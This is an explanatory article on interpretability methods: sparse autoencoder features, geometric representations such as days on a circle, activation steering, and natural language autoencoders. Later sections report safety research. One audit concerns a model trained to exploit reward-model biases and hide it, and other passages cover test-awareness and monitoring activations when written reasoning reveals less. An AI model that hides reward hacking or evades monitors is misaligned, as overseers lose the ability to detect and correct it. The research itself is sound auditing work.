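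Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of this drawback by combining several SAEs. They pooled the features, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable features. The method requires training several SAEs to get one.

Features can be stable across seeds and still be wrong, because the sparsity penalty favors absorption whatever the seed. For example, an SAE's "starts with L" feature could stay inactive on "lion" in all 96 runs and still count as stable.

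## What do the features show about how models store meaning?

If moving an embedding in some direction turns a statement into a question, this shows that the move was enough to change the particular texts that were edited. It doesn't establish that the model represents questions as that direction, because the encoder might shift the vector differently for a real question, and other directions might have worked just as well.

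There is also a geometrical reason for caution. A straight line connects any two points, so adding the difference between the vectors for Monday and Tuesday always turns the first into the second, whatever shape the days of the week form. A better test is whether the same difference works from many starting points. If a model stores a property as a direction *d*, then

$$x_B - x_A \approx d$$

should hold for every pair of texts *A* and *B* that differ only in that property.

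### Swapping words in SONAR

The students who worked on SONAR tested single words this way. This table lists the exact vectors they used for their edits, with underscores representing the filler characters.

| Difference vector | Added to | Decoded text |
|---|---|---|
| "_ _ _ cat _" minus "_ _ _ dog _" | "dog a bit dog b" | "cat a bit cat b" |
| "dog _ _ cat _" minus "dog _ _ dog _" | "dog is happy dog now" | "dog is happy cat now" |
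| "_ _ dog _ _ _" minus "_ dog _ _ _ _" | "_ cat _ _ _ _" | "_ _ cat _ _ _" |
| "_ _ apple _ _" minus "_ _ bit _ _" | "dog a bit dog b" | "dog a likes dog b" |

(For the last edit, the students' write-up gives the subtraction in the opposite order, presumably by mistake.)

The first two rows show that a word's contribution in SONAR depends on the rest of the text. If SONAR simply added up a separate contribution from each word in its position, everything the two texts share would cancel out in the subtraction. Both rows would then give the same vector, "cat in fourth place" minus "dog in fourth place", with the same effect. But one vector changes every "dog" and the other changes only the fourth word.

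One possible explanation is that the embedding stores what the text is about as well as which word goes where. In the first row, only one of the two texts mentions a dog, so the difference would include removing dogs from the text altogether. In the second row, both texts mention a dog, so the difference would mainly be the change to the fourth word. The students did not test this idea.

Position seems harder to describe with a direction. When the students moved "dog" through about 20 places in a sequence of filler characters, a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings formed an arc, with smaller steps at later positions. A different filler character gave a completely different arc, which is why the vector in the third row fails on texts with other fillers. SONAR can still decode such sequences correctly up to about 30 tokens.

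The failed edit in the last row is weaker evidence about the embedding, because the decoder may have overridden it. All these results come from a handful of artificial texts, and the students did not report how often each kind of edit works.

### Language and grammar

The students found a much more consistent difference between languages. They embedded about 300 English sentences and their Spanish translations. The vector from the English embedding to the Spanish one had nearly the same direction and length for every pair. Adding the average of these vectors to an English embedding made it almost identical to the embedding of its Spanish translation.

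Yet adding this vector did not change the decoded text. SONAR's decoder receives the output language as a separate token, so it has little need to get the language from the embedding. A direction can therefore encode information very regularly without affecting the output. If an SAE had a feature for this direction, the label "written in Spanish" could predict the input language perfectly, even though changing the feature would have no visible effect on the text. Changing Lee's French feature, by contrast, did change the output language.

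The evidence is limited to two related languages and short sentences that a language model probably wrote. The vector could also represent something that merely tends to differ between English and Spanish, such as sentence length.

SONAR must represent much of the meaning of translations in the same way, because their embeddings are so similar, and its training directly encouraged this. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for shared features in two ordinary language models, Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of each, using mostly English text. They also trained probes to detect grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender in 23 languages, and listed the 32 features that affected each probe most.

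The lists for the same property overlapped by up to 50%, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list. At 50%, two languages share about 21 of their 32 features, whereas random lists would share almost none. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that mattered in at least two languages, the Llama probes' average accuracy fell to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so a fairly small set accounted for most of the drop.

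The SAEs learned mainly from English, so they may have been more likely to find features that English shares with other languages than features specific to, say, Turkish. The overlap is therefore good evidence that shared features exist, but a less reliable estimate of how much grammar the models share across languages.

Brinkmann and colleagues also clamped single features while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the intended property, for example from present to past tense, and rarely changed the other properties they checked. For some properties, one feature was not enough. They also had to tune the feature values for each property and language. Some features that strongly affected a probe seemed to have little effect on the translation.

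### What survives averaging

For sentence embeddings, it matters whether the model stores a property linearly, meaning that a weighted sum can detect it. Suppose *w* holds the weights that detect adjectives in token vectors *x_t*. Applying the same weights to the average *s* of *T* tokens gives

$$w \cdot s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w \cdot x_t$$

which is the average of the tokens' scores. If two tokens out of ten are adjectives with a score of 1 and the rest score 0, the sentence scores 0.2. A linear property therefore survives averaging as a proportion, though the number doesn't show which words were adjectives. A property that needs a more complicated calculation has no such guarantee.

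Tehenan and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear probes on the token vectors of three embedding models. On the smallest model, the linear probe identified parts of speech with an accuracy of 0.89 and the nonlinear probe with 0.94, so most of this information is linear. The nonlinear probe had a clearer lead for dependency labels, which give a word's role in the sentence, such as subject or object. Neither kind of probe recovered a token's position well. SONAR may store position better because its decoder has to output the words in order, whereas these models only need to compare meanings.

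Dependency labels were also harder than parts of speech to predict from the features in the sparse dictionaries. Across 30 versions for the smallest model, F1 scores reached 0.87 for parts of speech but never exceeded 0.44 for dependency labels. Features associated with subjects, objects and the root of the sentence, usually its main verb, contributed most to the averaged embedding.

Tehenan and colleagues conclude that many semantic and syntactic properties are linear, but they probed only for grammar and position. The evidence about meaning is mostly indirect, such as the large contribution from nouns and verbs.

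Lee's dictionaries contain many features for subject matter. The larger embedding models had more specific ones and more features for particular words and phrases, but their dictionaries were also larger. Training dictionaries of equal size on all four models would help show whether larger models separate meanings more finely.

### Days on a circle

Some concepts don't fit on a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. If the days are numbered from 0 to 6, day *k* lies at approximately

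$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

in a suitable plane. Months form a circle too.

Latitude and longitude also need two dimensions, but they are two separate features. To exclude such cases, Engels and colleagues count a feature as irreducible only if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or are never active together. A circle passes because its coordinates constrain each other. On a unit circle, for example, if one coordinate is 1, the other must be 0.

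They found the circles with SAEs by grouping features with similar directions, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time, and scoring the resulting shapes for irreducibility. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively. They found few other interpretable shapes and were unsure whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

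Engels and colleagues then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is". In early layers, they moved the day to a new position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average. This changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so the circle holds the day that the model uses. Because the circle lies in a flat plane, they call it linear, though not one-dimensional.

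A circle of weekdays or months doesn't show that a model does calendar sums by rotating around it. GPT-2 has the circle but solved only 8 of 49 weekday problems, about as many as guessing would. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition instead. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the intermediate result into a plain addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 and never named a month. The circle for the answer appeared only several layers after the addition. The model therefore seems to store the month on a circle but calculate with a number.

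### Straight edits to curved concepts

On a perfect circle, no single vector means "one day later". The difference between Monday and Tuesday is about (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday gives a point well outside the circle, about a third of the way back towards Wednesday.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared straight edits between days of the week with edits along a curve through the average activations for each day. In a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the curved path shifted probability steadily from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. The straight path also reaches Thursday if it goes the full distance, but it made probability jump between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes favoured unrelated words near the midpoint. With the days on a circle of radius 1, that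 midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre, where hardly anything distinguishes one day from another.

To measure how unnatural the outputs were, they fitted another curve through the model's unsteered output probabilities. They then compared each steered output *p* with the nearest point *q* on that curve:

$$D(p, q) = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\, q_i}$$

The distance is 0 if the two are identical. These are the totals over a whole path:

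| Concept | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The comparison favours the curve, which passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, while the straight path uses only its two endpoints. The difference between the paths matters most for partial changes, such as making a person in a story slightly older. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found a similar result for numerical predictions. Steering along a straight path pushed a model's outputs far from the intended distribution, and following the curve kept them closer.

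### A ring or seven spokes?

The seven days of the week can lie on a circle without the positions between them meaning anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" moved a day slightly towards its neighbours, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea on Llama 3.1 8B in *Spokes, not a Ring* and found little support for it.

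Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Weather phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts. Gupta and colleagues then had the model complete "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving Wednesday halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move outside the circle's plane made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model represents the time of day mostly outside that plane.

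Uncertainty about the day didn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre as the choice became more even. Gupta and colleagues therefore describe the days as seven spokes. When they steered around the circle in an early layer, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. The smooth changes that Wurgaft and colleagues saw came from steering close to the output, where fewer layers remain to turn a gradual change into a step.

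Spokes fit an SAE's assumptions better than a ring does, since each day has a direction whose strength falls as the model becomes less certain. But days of the week are already separate categories. Gupta and colleagues did not test ages, colours or temperatures, which could be more continuous. They also caution that researchers don't fully understand why some regions respond less to changes than others.

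### How SAEs divide a curve

An SAE could rebuild every point on a circle from the same small group of features, but several would usually have to be active at once. The sparsity penalty favours a separate feature for each part of the circle, so that one active feature is often enough to rebuild a point. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call this tiling in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and looked at concepts such as days, colours and years. The SAEs preserved the shapes but spread them over partly redundant features that far outnumbered the dimensions required. Among the features for years, some responded to the last digit and were active every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

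Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAEs with different seeds disagree partly because there are many equally good ways to divide a curve. The pieces are also hard to put back together. Features for the same concept often had dissimilar directions, so grouping them by direction, as Engels and colleagues did, can miss them. Grouping features by how strongly one's activity predicts another's worked better. It recovered the groups for temperature and colour, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

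A simplified example shows why changing one of these features can go wrong. Suppose an SAE has one feature for each day, with directions evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and a researcher wants to change Monday to Thursday:

| Edit to the Monday vector | Where the result points | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| Add Thursday's direction once | Midway between Tuesday and Wednesday | 0.45 |
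| Add Thursday's direction twice | Between Wednesday and Thursday | 1.18 |
| Set Monday to 0 and Thursday to 1 | Thursday | 1 |

Adding the Thursday feature while Monday is still there produces a weak signal for Tuesday and Wednesday. Adding more Thursday pushes the result outside the circle without quite reaching Thursday's direction. The edit works only if the researcher also removes Monday. Changing 1987 to 1994 could mean replacing the decade feature, the last-digit feature, and any others that partly duplicate them.

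## Can written descriptions replace a fixed list of features?

An SAE may need several features to represent a single year, but a written description can name it. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a few paragraphs of ordinary English replace the learned dictionary of features, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out. An NLA turns a vector into text and back, the reverse of a text autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

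### How the two models learn

An NLA consists of two models, both made from copies of the model whose activations they describe. One of them, the verbalizer, takes an activation and writes a description of it. Its prompt is a request to explain a vector. The activation is multiplied by a constant and replaces the input vector of one of the prompt's tokens.

The reconstructor estimates the original activation from its description alone. It is a copy of the model that ends at the layer the activation came from. It processes the description inside a fixed prompt, and a learned matrix and constant turn its activation at the last token into the estimate.

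Training makes the average reconstruction error small:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\,\|h - R(z)\|_2^2$$

Here *h* is an activation scaled to length 1, *z* is a description sampled from the verbalizer *V*, and *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's estimate. The fraction of variance explained is defined as it is for an SAE.

An unprepared verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle layer's activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore started with text summaries. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 for the four or five features most useful to a language model for predicting what came next. The verbalizer learned to write this summary from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This stage typically brought the variance explained to 0.3–0.4.

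The next stage trains both models without summaries. The reconstructor keeps learning by ordinary regression, with the verbalizer's descriptions as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because the gradient of the error can't pass back through a choice of words. Its reward is higher when the reconstruction error is lower. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes a group of descriptions for each activation. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes descriptions like the fourth more likely and descriptions like the first less likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model helps keep the text readable.

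The variance explained rose to between 0.6 and 0.8, with each doubling of the number of training steps adding roughly the same amount. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs had similar scores, but the models, layers and scaling differ too much to rank the two methods.

### Does the description come from the activation?

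The loss doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, so training could produce a code that only the reconstructor understands. In early experiments without the summary stage, the descriptions in some runs did become garbled while the variance explained went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the finished NLAs for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text.

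Copying is a simpler shortcut. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual objection to such methods, that a model can rewrite the text near the activation without using the activation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) measured how well copying could work for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They gave one NLA the activations of 12 consecutive tokens, and its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the text, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. A reconstructor they trained on the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the NLA. An NLA could therefore get a respectable score largely by quoting the text.

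Models with a secret word provide better evidence that the descriptions use the activations. Researchers train such a model to hint at a word but never say it, so a description that only copied the text would not reveal the word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used an NLA to describe the difference between each model's activations and those of its original version. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models.

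Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions contain information that a model encodes internally but can't output when asked. They prompted Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of an essay's writer, the age group of a blogger or the period of a book. They worded each question in 32 ways and gave the model either the text or an NLA's descriptions of its activations on that text. With almost every wording, it answered more accurately from the descriptions. This advantage may shrink for stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

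Descriptions can become less useful even as reconstructions improve. Results on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about how the model had solved a math problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that these details contribute little to the reconstruction, so training replaces them with others that contribute more.

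### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions to test whether they capture something that affects the model's output. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit many times, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers then changed the plan:

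1. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, along with "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese".
2. They turned the original description *z* and the edited description *z′* into activations with the reconstructor.
3. They subtracted one from the other to get Δ = *R*(*z′*) − *R*(*z*).
4. They scaled this difference and added it to the model's activation at the line break.

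The formula for the last step is

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

where *α* is the length of the change as a fraction of the activation's length. When *α* was 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions. The most common endings were now "mouse" and "house", about equally often. One completion was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", which has the new animal but no longer rhymes with "grab it".

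The steering succeeded only about half the time. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat" and "that of a mouse. (Slightly humorous context intended)". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the steering may have failed because the plan matters more at another layer, because it is spread over several tokens, or because the reconstructor rebuilt it badly.

Using the difference between two reconstructions serves the same purpose as adding back the error after an SAE edit. Let *e* = *h* − *R*(*z*) be the part of the activation that the original description fails to rebuild. Before any scaling, adding Δ gives

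$$h + R(z') - R(z) = R(z') + e$$

so the edit keeps that part. Replacing the whole activation with *R*(*z′*), scaled to the right length, would lose it. When the researchers tried this on Opus 4.6, the model's behaviour did not change. On the older Claude Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse", using an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The choice of layer may therefore explain part of the trouble with Opus.

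Because of the scaling, the descriptions determine only the direction of the edit, and the researcher must choose its strength. An *α* of 0.5 is close to Louapre's best setting for the Eiffel Tower, though he steered at every token and the change was needed at only one token in the couplet.

The edited description is full of the word "mouse", so the edit might just make the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description of one token in the formula so that even numbers led to a penalty instead of a reward. They averaged the resulting vectors over five descriptions and added the average at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did without the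 edit, and more often than with a random vector, while still always answering with a number.

This is better evidence that the description captures how the model understands its situation, because the edit contains no instruction to write an odd number. But it doesn't show that the model took the edit to mean a penalty. Opus 4.6 always gives an odd number when there is no reward formula, so an edit that only weakened the idea of a reward could have had the same effect. Comparing the edit with a random vector doesn't rule this out, but testing an edit that removed the reward without adding a penalty would help. The behaviour also depended on the size of the reward and on sampling settings, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

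### Which claims to trust

The description of the couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", though the prompt mentioned neither a jacket nor painting. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the research, gives this as an example of a false detail. These mistakes are common, and their rate stayed roughly the same throughout training.

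Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then extracted the claims in the NLA's descriptions that could be checked against the text and judged whether each was true. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the subject. For example, the NLA's description of a text about Korean historical records included the false claim that the text named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real collection of such records.

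The researchers also compared descriptions of the last ten tokens of each text. Claims that appeared at several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to reliably tell whether a single claim was true.

They advise reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. Readers can check details against the original text, and should confirm important findings with another method. The study covers only claims about the text, because nobody can look up what a model was "thinking". Repetition may also be a weaker guide for claims about the model's thinking, because the same verbalizer writes every description and could make the same mistake at every token.

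Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by adding a second reward. A language model compared each description with the preceding text and four possible continuations, and gave it a score *s* from 1 to 9. Training then added

$$0.0213 \times \frac{s - 5}{4}$$

to the reward for reconstruction. Using this reward for only the last 50 of 550 rounds made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, though the descriptions became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added by steering.

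Using the extra reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. For example, one text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the extra reward throughout described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting", which is accurate but much less informative.

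### Written descriptions and SAE features compared

An NLA can describe concepts for which an SAE has no feature. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training included invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Haiku then learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent without access to the training data had to discover the motive. By Anthropic's account, it succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The SAE, trained only on general text, revealed features for individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

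The NLA had also trained only on general text, but it started as a copy of the model under investigation, which had learned from the invented documents. Its descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study, which is useful in an investigation, but the name could have come from the verbalizer's memory instead of the activation. Descriptions from NLAs for a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

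An NLA's descriptions can also omit concepts they should include. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the descriptions of nearby tokens didn't mention this. A concept's absence from a description is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it, as is also true for an SAE.

Descriptions are easier to read than a list of features because they need no separate labels and can express relationships, such as "even numbers earn a reward". But they are not always well written, and their quality declined steadily during training. Feature lists are easier to compare across texts because each feature keeps the same direction and label. Two descriptions of the same activation can differ because the verbalizer's wording is partly random.

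This difference also affects edits. Clamping an SAE feature changes the activation predictably, whereas the effect of changing a word in a description depends on the other words and on how the reconstructor processes them. Written edits are more flexible, since changing reward to penalty didn't require finding a suitable feature first. But there is little evidence that they are more precise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues were not trying to beat existing steering methods, and they did not test the edited model's general abilities or closely related behaviours.

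SAE features are easier to check than NLA descriptions because each feature value comes from a weighted sum and a simple cut-off. The verbalizer is a whole language model, so a reader can't tell which part of the activation led to a claim, or whether it inferred something that the activation doesn't contain. Researchers can use the two methods together. In one case, Opus 4.6 correctly answered 491 to a math problem although a faulty tool had returned 492. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. Researchers then traced the influence of SAE features on the answer and found that features for numbers ending in 91 had been active since the original question.

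NLAs take far more compute to run than SAEs. An SAE needs only a small calculation for each activation, and its labels can be reused. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, or 5 million for a transcript of 10,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider 10,000 tokens about the longest transcript that is practical to describe in full.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the number of descriptions by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. With groups of 16 tokens, a 10,000-token transcript would need 625 descriptions instead of 10,000. Averaging made it harder to find a secret word, which showed up mainly at the start of the model's answer. But it helped reveal when Qwen had invented information, because signs of the invention were present throughout the invented passage. This worked as long as the group was no longer than the passage.

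### Describing a single SAE feature

An NLA can sometimes describe an SAE feature too, which offers an alternative to automated labels based on example texts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, an article on Neuronpedia's blog, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave the verbalizer a single feature's direction instead of a full activation. For some features, the description was passable and matched the texts that activated the feature most strongly. They tested this only informally and did not know why it worked, given that NLAs are trained on full activations.

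Lin and Chanin tried the reverse, giving the reconstructor a feature's label, but the resulting vector almost always had a low cosine similarity with the feature's direction. One likely reason is that the reconstructor has learned to produce full activations, which contain many features. If an activation were the sum of 100 equally strong features at right angles to each other, its cosine similarity with each of them would be only 0.1. Subtracting the reconstruction of a neutral description from that of the label, much as in the mouse edit, might give a fairer test.

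*SAEVerbalizer* trains language models to explain feature directions. The model receives a direction and a short fixed prompt, with no example texts. A separate adapter can convert directions from another language model, so one verbalizer can explain features from several models.

Describing a vector that combines several concepts is less reliable. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tested this with analogies like "king" minus "man" plus "woman". Most descriptions named the word the analogy should produce, but few mentioned the subtracted word. A description of an edit could therefore include what the edit adds but omit what it removes.

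### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain neural networks completely by splitting them into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that the team now focused more on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models can reason more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading a model's written reasoning may reveal less than it used to.

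Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly. The team also investigates cases of unwanted behaviour, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, where it often matters what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic has already used NLAs for similar work, auditing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. But in May it considered them impractical for large-scale monitoring of a model during training.
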